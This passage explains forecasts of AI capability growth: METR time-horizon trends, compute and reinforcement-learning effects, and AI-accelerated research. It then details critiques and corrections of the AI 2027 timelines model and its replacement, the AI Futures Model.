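Even if each doubling of task length is equally hard, the trend can speed up or slow down because the effort behind AI progress changes over time. AI companies have improved their models by buying more computing power, finding better training methods and hiring more researchers, and all of these inputs grew quickly between 2019 and 2025. METR's chart plots task length only against date, so anyone who extends its line assumes that these inputs will keep growing at about the same rates.

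### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put computing power, or compute, in place of the date. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. A training method that is twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

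Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

F is the function that links the horizon to effective compute, AC. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second formula makes the percentage growth of A proportional to E^λ/A^β. That growth is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens once A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If companies also split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the horizon's growth depends on compute alone:

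growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves. The horizon's growth rate would then halve too, and a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

This only works if γ stays the same as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did, because compute and horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. As a check, they looked at two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models that differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model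 used its compute. But the lines levelled off a little at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45, which means the horizon doubles when effective compute grows 4.6-fold. If training compute quadruples in a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon doubles about every seven months. This agrees with METR's trend, but the agreement isn't independent evidence because the researchers derived their 3.5 estimate from that trend.

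Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four, because the 80% horizon is a few doublings behind and those last doublings fall in the years of slower compute growth. If γ declines as models get bigger, the delays grow further, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

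If the latest pace holds, a slowdown in 2028 would mostly affect tasks longer than a month. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 50% horizon of one work week in November 2026 would reach a month around July 2027, and an 80% horizon a fifth as long would reach it around March 2028.

The slowdown might also come later than OpenAI's 2025 projections implied, because revenue pays for compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, which speeds up overall growth even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI grows faster than before. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

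Horizons now double almost twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025, so under Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute should also be growing almost twice as fast. But METR is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Whitfill and colleagues warned that their model holds only while compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress.

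### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning (RL). From 2024, AI companies put far more effort into RL. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on TH1.1 from early 2026, argues that this sped up the growth in time horizons and that the boost would soon fade.

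RL compute could grow quickly because it started as a small share of training compute. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on RL, and the total quadruples every year. Raising RL's share to 10% multiplies its compute by 40 in one year, and raising the share to 50% multiplies it by 20 in the next. After that the share can at most double, so RL compute can't grow much faster than the total.

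The commentary puts the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and in one scenario the doubling time returned to the old rate of seven months by 2027. Two years at the faster rate would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or roughly two years ahead of it. On METR's chart, the line would be steeper for a while and then run parallel to the old trend.

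Progress sped up around the time that reasoning models and heavier RL arrived. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up in its capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons to October 2024. A comparison of two OpenAI models is stronger evidence for RL's role. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to RL.

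RL may also explain why WeirdML was the benchmark that showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. But within the same few months, models also began to reason at length and use more compute at run time, so it is hard to say how much RL contributed. Ord has argued that the extra compute was the main cause. That boost would also be temporary, though Greenblatt disputes the argument.

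In February 2026, the boost to 80% horizons seemed to be fading. Claude Opus 4.6 had jumped ahead on METR's 50% horizon, but a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that its 80% horizon lay almost on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Another commenter thought 80% horizons had returned to their earlier slope after o3.

Growth in 50% horizons didn't slow as the year went on. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues published in November nearly matches the commentary's figure for 2024 and 2025. Growth could still slow in 2027. It is also possible that RL can no longer grow quickly and that something else has taken its place.

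### Pretraining speeds up again

Pretraining is one possible driver. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has been falling since GPT-5.3. On this evidence, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning models and the later stages of training.

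*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. AI as a whole did not necessarily improve seven times as fast, because loss doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's loss curve.

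OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two broader measures, the ECI and a METR index called MCI, do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra output, which could explain the discrepancy.

The break also has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its backlog of ideas, and then used computing power it already had. People could have done most of that work. If so, the fast improvement should end once the backlog is used up, whereas AI-driven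 progress could continue.

A change in measurement may exaggerate the break. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and with GPT-4o OpenAI switched to tokens that tend to be longer, which makes each one harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the measured progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is too small and the early line is too flat. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't explain the fall in loss in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

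### When AI speeds up AI research

AI may also be improving faster because better models help researchers write code and run experiments. The next models then arrive sooner and help even more.

The independent estimate from TH1.1 is a doubling time of 4.3 months. If all progress becomes 1.7 times as fast, the doubling time falls to 4.3 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.5 months. A research speed-up of 1.7 has less effect if some progress comes from buying more compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. If only the software half becomes 1.7 times as fast, overall progress is 1.35 times as fast, and the doubling time falls to about 3.2 months.

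A constant 1.7-fold speed-up produces a kinked exponential, in which the growth rate rises once and then stays the same. For the curve to keep bending, the speed-up has to grow as models improve. Suppose each doubling of the horizon would take 4.3 months at the original pace, and each one makes all later progress 10% faster. Successive doublings then take 4.3, 3.9, 3.6 and 3.2 months, and after six of them progress is about 1.8 times as fast as at the start. This is nearly the r = 0.9 curve from *AI 2027*, even though each doubling takes as much work as the last. If longer tasks also became progressively easier to reach, the curve would bend more sharply.

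Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, which slows progress. If each doubling needed 10% more research than the one before, the extra work would cancel the 10% speed-up, and growth would stay exponential.

Davidson and Houlden model this contest for a company where AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. The amount of AI labour is proportional to S, the quality of the software, so

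dS/dt ∝ S^(λα) × S^(1−β)

Here α is the importance of labour relative to experiments, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. If λα is 0.6, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last when β is 0.5, making growth superexponential, and 7% more when β is 0.7.

Whether AI research would accelerate itself in this way therefore depends on whether λα/β is above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. Whitfill and colleagues quote estimates for OpenAI that imply a value of only 0.64. At that value, software progress would slow if compute stopped growing, but would settle at a steady rate if compute kept growing steadily. AI's help could then make the trend steeper without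 making it superexponential for long.

Even a ratio above 1 wouldn't produce endless acceleration, because software can't become infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. They give about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

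### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, from 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure this feedback. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and that METR is unsure how it relates to broader real-world ability.

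The published case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it found a 1.4-fold speed-up. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure is a better match for METR's time horizons, which also cover several companies. It would reduce a doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.1 months, compared with the 3.6 months METR found in November.

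METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. But METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, so AI may be sustaining a speed-up that began for other reasons.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because most of the key evidence is redacted, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't examine the reasoning behind that finding either.

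dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI chart and found that the visible data also fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump might have come from a larger model and might not recur. Under either interpretation, comparing progress before and after a single date can't show whether the pace is still rising.

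The estimate has risen as METR and Anthropic included more models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had earlier reported about 1.7 and that adding unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several forecasters moved their dates after the assessment.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra pointed out the day after METR's assessment. Part of the progress comes from compute, so software would have to improve more than twice as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute for experiments stays fixed, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour.

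The table applies this reasoning to several speed-ups, using Davidson and Houlden's assumption that compute and software each contribute half of progress.

| Overall speed-up | Doubling time (originally 4.3 months) | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.3 months | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 months | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 months | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.4 months | 5 | 25 |

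Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take four to nine times the labour, and raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra considers the calculation very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, about twelvefold.

Other measurements of researchers' productivity vary widely. In July 2026, METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of about fourfold from Anthropic and twofold from a METR study, and noted that both figures came with caveats. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as many lines of code as before, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

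Experiments with developers have also become less informative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, while newer models appear to speed them up. But METR's follow-up trial probably understated the benefit, because some developers who expected AI to speed up their work refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the trial.

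AI helps with research but doesn't yet do it alone. METR found that Anthropic's AI couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

The work that AI can't do limits how far the feedback can go. If people still have to do a tenth of the research at their old speed, AI can't make research labour more than ten times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. Cotra's estimate is already about tenfold. For labour to speed up much further, AI would have to take over more of the work people still do, probably including the most important parts of model training.

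## How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date, and what critics found

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published in April alongside the *AI 2027* scenario, was meant to show why 2027 was a plausible date. It calculated when METR's trend would reach a level that could transform AI research. The calculation relied on a guess about how sharply the trend would bend upward, made long before anyone could measure AI on month-long tasks.

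AI 2027 forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Under its definition, 5% of the company's computing power would be enough to run 30 copies of the AI for each human research engineer, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not choosing which experiment to run.

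Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Most of the criticism concerns this method.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The calculation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The two forecasters had to judge how long the horizon would need to become, and their answers were very different. Lifland thought an AI that could replace a company's programmers would need to handle tasks that take the best engineers six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and its test-takers were slower than a company's own staff. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, partly because METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

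Both put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 months. The 4.5-month figure is a compromise between METR's estimate of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and two shorter estimates from recent data, 3.5 and 2.5 months.

Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and subexponential growth 10%. Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50%, superexponential 40% and subexponential 10%. Each doubling took 10% less time than the last in superexponential runs (the geometric curve with r = 0.9) and 10% more in subexponential runs.

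The model then makes two smaller adjustments. It adds about four months because an AI with a long enough horizon may still be too slow or too expensive to count as a superhuman coder. It subtracts about 1.2 months because companies have better AI systems than the ones they have released.

All these times are for AI research continuing at its 2024 pace. The last step adds the speedup from AI starting to help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. At the start, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, this multiplier is 8.5 in Lifland's estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's.

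The table applies these steps to Lifland's middle estimates, starting in April 2025. It leaves out the model's slowdown in compute and hiring towards the end of the decade.

| | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings at the 2024 pace of research | 37 months | 73 months |
| After adding four months for speed and cost | 41 months | 77 months |
| After research speed-ups | 21 months | 40 months |
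| After subtracting 1.2 months for unreleased models | 20 months | 39 months |
| Superhuman coder arrives | December 2026 | July 2028 |

The published forecast came from running the calculation many times with values drawn from the forecasters' ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, between the two dates in the table, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

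The other method, benchmarks and gaps, uses the horizon trend for only part of its forecast. It starts when AI matches the best human scores on METR's RE-Bench research problems, then extends the horizon to tasks that take people about two to four weeks. Lifland estimated that this extension would take 18 months at the 2024 pace. He then added about two years, based on direct guesses, for things METR's tasks leave out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. The method's median forecast was December 2028.

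Lifland trusted this method more than the simpler one, but titotal trusted it less. The forecasters had to guess what the horizon and its doubling time would be at a future starting point, and the simulation didn't use the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. They later agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it.

For their final estimates, the forecasters also considered factors outside the two models. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

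The scenario's date did not come from the model either. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an August interview, Lifland recalled that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Lifland said the timelines forecast was mainly an explanation of their reasoning.

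### Running the model backwards

In June 2025, titotal tested the model with a backcast, running it backwards and comparing the result with what had already happened. The 2025 starting point is arbitrary, so a curve that describes AI progress well should also come close to earlier measurements.

The research speed-ups fitted the past badly. Using Jurkovic's numbers, titotal calculated that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. For earlier years, the speed-up multiplier fell below 1, which would imply that AI tools had slowed researchers down.

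The authors traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant only the extra speed, the multiplier minus 1, to grow exponentially. The code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially instead. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended multiplier is

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87

but the code gave

1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06

The intended formula never falls below 1, however far back it runs. A reader of titotal's critique had suggested nearly the same fix, keeping the human contribution constant and letting only the AI contribution grow. The authors checked the corrected formula against six people's estimates of how much earlier models had sped up research, and the results were close. But all six people were connected with the project, and their estimates were guesses too.

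The bug also affected the backcast of time horizons. The next table shows a rough backcast from 15 minutes in April 2025, using Lifland's middle estimates, with METR's 80% horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for comparison.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-3.5 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by METR | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Superexponential, as published | 12 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Superexponential, bug fixed | 4 seconds | 18 seconds |
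| Exponential, as published | 0.7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Exponential, bug fixed | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds |

As published, the superexponential curve is about five times too high. The exponential curve looks much better, helped by two errors that partly cancel out. Its doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for the long-run trend, and the bug makes past research too slow. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve is within about a factor of two of both measurements, while the exponential curve is far too low for GPT-3.

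titotal had argued that such a poor fit didn't justify giving the superexponential curve about 40% of the probability. The authors replied that the corrected curve fits well, though they admitted that this was partly luck, because they hadn't tried a backcast before publishing. They also give less weight to the earliest models.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, doubts that the curve needs to match the past. On this view, it describes an acceleration that is still to come, so it would fit old data only if someone had designed it to. If that is right, old data can't count for or against the curve, and the case for it depends entirely on the arguments about long tasks.

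The authors withdrew one argument about past data. They had suggested that the trend would look more superexponential if it accounted for the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal showed that accounting for this delay makes growth look slower. Suppose a company releases two models 24 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second after one month. The company finished the models 30 months apart, so progress was a fifth slower than it looks from the release dates.

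### A start of 15 milliseconds

Before titotal's critique, a reader named Peter Johnson had noticed that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI already was. Johnson reported on the online forum LessWrong that the superexponential case predicted nearly the same dates for starting horizons between 15 milliseconds and four hours.

This happens because the geometric curve's singularity date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With Lifland's middle estimates and no research speed-ups, a 15-minute horizon grows to ten years of work in 37 months. A 15-millisecond horizon takes 43 months, although it needs 16 more doublings. On the exponential curve, those doublings add six years. Another user ran the full mix of growth shapes from 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

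The superexponential runs also strongly affect the overall median, because most of them finish before most of the exponential ones. As another reader pointed out, if 45% of all runs finish early, the median falls among the fastest exponential runs. More uncertainty about exponential growth would then make the median earlier.

Lifland at first defended these results because the medians still varied from 2027 to 2035, but he later agreed that the behaviour was probably wrong. The forecasters had a 15-minute horizon in mind when they chose a 45% chance of acceleration, and would have chosen a much lower one for a horizon of 15 milliseconds.

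In a May 2025 update, Lifland made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons. Growth was now superexponential from the start in 25% of runs, and at some point in about 90%. titotal thought a curve that starts exponential and later becomes superexponential was no better justified. Lifland answered that the argument from planning and error correction is stronger for longer tasks. Mowshowitz agreed that the original model fails at very short horizons but thought this mattered little, because nobody was forecasting from horizons that short.

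The problem matters even at realistic horizons. Lifland's horizon of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, but in the superexponential case they give dates less than eight months apart before research speed-ups. The forecasters' largest disagreement therefore has little effect on these runs. The 10% reduction per doubling matters much more, but the original model treated it as certain.

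titotal also asked what could cause such fast growth. Without any research speed-ups, the superexponential curve takes about five weeks to go from 1,000 years of work to 10,000. Compute and staff hardly change in five weeks, and training a new model usually takes longer. The forecast ends well before that point, but even at Lifland's ten-year requirement, a doubling takes only about 25 days.

### Speed-ups inside the exponential case

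The forecast gives exponential growth a 45% chance, but titotal pointed out that even this case curves upward on METR's chart, because the research speed-ups apply to every run. With Lifland's middle estimates, the doubling time in the "exponential" case falls from 4.3 months to about four weeks by the time a superhuman coder arrives. A superexponential run curves upward both because of these speed-ups and because its doubling time is assumed to shrink even without them.

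The authors replied that the growth is exponential relative to research progress, not calendar time. They said this was hard to communicate and added a note that the growth shapes apply before AI automates research.

Johnson raised a more serious objection, arguing that the forecasters had counted one piece of evidence twice. They had cited the faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 as evidence that longer tasks become easier to reach. But they had also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the same growth.

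Mowshowitz had a similar worry but decided that the model wasn't double counting, since easier tasks and faster research are separate effects. That is a fair defence of the model's structure, but it doesn't fully answer Johnson, because two separate effects can still be rival explanations for the same speed-up, in which case the data support each one less.

By December 2025, AI 2027's authors agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for superexponential growth. They still thought the 45% probability they had given it was too low, mainly because of the conceptual arguments about long tasks and infinite horizons.

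### The publicised graph

Many people knew the forecast from a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed METR's measurements and a curve bending upwards through them towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging, shared later versions of the graph when new results came out. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's newest models had landed on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo said the results seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction, but that it was "way too early to call".

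titotal discovered that the curve hadn't come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

Lifland explained that the curve was a simplified stand-in. The team had used 15% to allow roughly for research speed-ups, and he had run out of time to replace the curve with a real run. He then compared the curve with runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and agreed that it wasn't representative.

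The authors later found that the curve didn't match its caption either. A bug had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. Only a few doublings of the logarithm fit between eight seconds and several years, so the 15% had much less effect than they intended.

The AI 2027 team apologised for the wrong graph and corrected the website, but thought titotal had overstated the mistake. The published curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the forecasting model, so AI models that landed on the curve were ahead of the actual forecast. The team argued that the graph had therefore understated their case.

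This is a reasonable point about how fast horizons were growing, but the authors conceded that the results were better evidence of the pace than of acceleration. The graph also misled people because the published forecasting model had not produced its curve. Anyone who saw new AI systems land on the curve would naturally have taken this as a successful test of that model.

### Six curves through the same points

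titotal fitted six defensible curves to METR's data to show how little one could conclude from it. Each curve rests on different assumptions about which measurements to trust and what happens next. The table shows when they each reach the time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder needs.

| Account of the trend | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest models don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
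| *AI 2027*'s superexponential case with Jurkovic's middle estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, following a quadratic curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them, and chose the ten-hour ceiling arbitrarily. *AI 2027*, on this account, had picked one narrow set of possibilities and hadn't shown why it was the right one.

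The AI 2027 team liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog, but they disagreed with the critic about how plausible the curves were. Lifland found the quadratic curve less convincing than the geometric one, assuming that growth was superexponential. Mowshowitz added that forecasters know more about AI than METR's 11 or so data points show, so they needn't treat every curve that fits as equally likely.

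Five of the six curves reach even Lifland's demanding requirement by 2035. titotal attributed this to assumptions that most of the curves share: that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is achievable soon, and that METR's horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. None of the six curves allows for an AI that reaches a ten-year horizon on METR's scale without being a superhuman coder, which could happen if METR's tasks miss something essential about research.

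### How the corrections moved the date

Johnson's criticism led Lifland to make a first round of changes to the time-horizon model in May 2025, which moved its median from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic list how much each change contributed.

| Change to the model | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Taking better account of how research gets harder over time | 13 months later |
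| Making superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about the 10% reduction per doubling | 1 month later |
| Raising software's share of progress from 50 to 55% | 1 month earlier |

Each effect comes from its own set of simulations, so the effects don't add up exactly to the 18-month change. The largest correction was to research speed-ups, not to the shape of METR's trend. The same round of changes moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

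The bug behind titotal's backcast accounted for another nine months. That agrees with the earlier calculation from Lifland's middle estimates, in which fixing the bug delays a superhuman coder by about five months in the superexponential case and ten in the exponential case.

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

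In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo said the critique wouldn't move their overall median much. Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might.

The authors also found a mistake in Lifland's estimate of how long an AI would take to become fast and cheap enough. His estimate in the benchmarks-and-gaps method was about seven months. Correcting the mistake would have given him about eight months with one set of data and nearly two years with another. Lifland and Jurkovic don't say how much this would change the median.

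titotal welcomed some of the May changes but thought most of the objections still stood. The revised model had more equations and more parameters, and nobody had tested it against past data. With so few measurements, titotal argued, adding detail can easily make a model worse.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

As a physicist, titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual support or a good record of matching data before anyone acts on it. titotal wrote the critique partly because people had made life decisions based on *AI 2027*, and advised them to choose plans that would hold up however AI develops and avoid plans that would go badly if the forecast were wrong.

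The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to pay for years of study before the career begins, and ignoring AI means betting that it won't disrupt that career soon. The authors think intuition combined with a model is a better guide than intuition alone. They compared their work to military wargames, which can be useful without predicting how a war will go.

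They also regarded large corrections as normal in a young field. They said that fixing some key estimates in Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI progress would move its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Errors in such models can evidently make forecasts too late as well as too early.

Mowshowitz largely sided with AI 2027. Forecasts that involve people will never be as accurate as those in physics, and in most discussions of AI the alternative is a number that someone made up. But he thought a model has to be good enough to use, not just the best available. He judged that this one was, although he would have relied mostly on the simpler horizon model and given it more uncertainty. He found 2027 plausible for a superhuman coder, but his own median was substantially later.

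A writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, accepted most of titotal's technical criticism but questioned the advice. The writer argued that doing nothing is also a bet, and that in AI policy there may be no plan that suits every timeline. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. If no plan works well in both cases, even rough evidence about dates is useful. The writer acknowledged that acting on short timelines and being wrong can damage careers and credibility.

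Another commenter there gave examples of models that had been worse than having no model. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. A well-known paper on government debt helped justify austerity in Europe in the 2010s, but became much less convincing after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error. A precise-looking result can give people more confidence than the evidence supports.

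One of titotal's readers on LessWrong had a similar complaint about *AI 2027*. The intuitions of forecasters with a good record and a simple extrapolation of a trend are different kinds of evidence, and this reader thought the technical presentation made the forecast look more like an extrapolation than it was. Lifland agreed that readers could have gotten the wrong impression. In December, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

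Publishing the calculation let two outsiders find problems that moved the date by 27 months, which they couldn't have done with an unexplained hunch. Until then, though, the model seemed to support the scenario more strongly than it should have. Its median of August 2027 was only five months after the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, but the two dates no longer agreed closely once the authors corrected their mistakes.

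AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

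## The AI Futures Model and the move away from time horizons

The *AI 2027* model extrapolated METR's trend over calendar time, then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI's help with research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced its replacement, which extrapolates the trend over effective compute, a combined measure of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The new model predicts the same progress along the trend from a given rise in effective compute, whether that rise takes six months or three years.

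The main milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder.

The calculation starts by estimating how effective compute has grown over time, so that METR's time horizons can be plotted against effective compute instead of dates. It then extends the new trend to the 80% horizon that the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. The model takes the effective compute at that point as its target and doesn't use time horizons for anything else.

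The rest of the model estimates when a lab will reach the target. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and at the target it can do all of them. More coding labour lets the lab run more experiments, which improve its software and so raise effective compute. This loop slows down because experiments also need compute, new ideas get harder to find, and extra coders get in one another's way. By default, quadrupling the number of coders helps only as much as doubling their speed.

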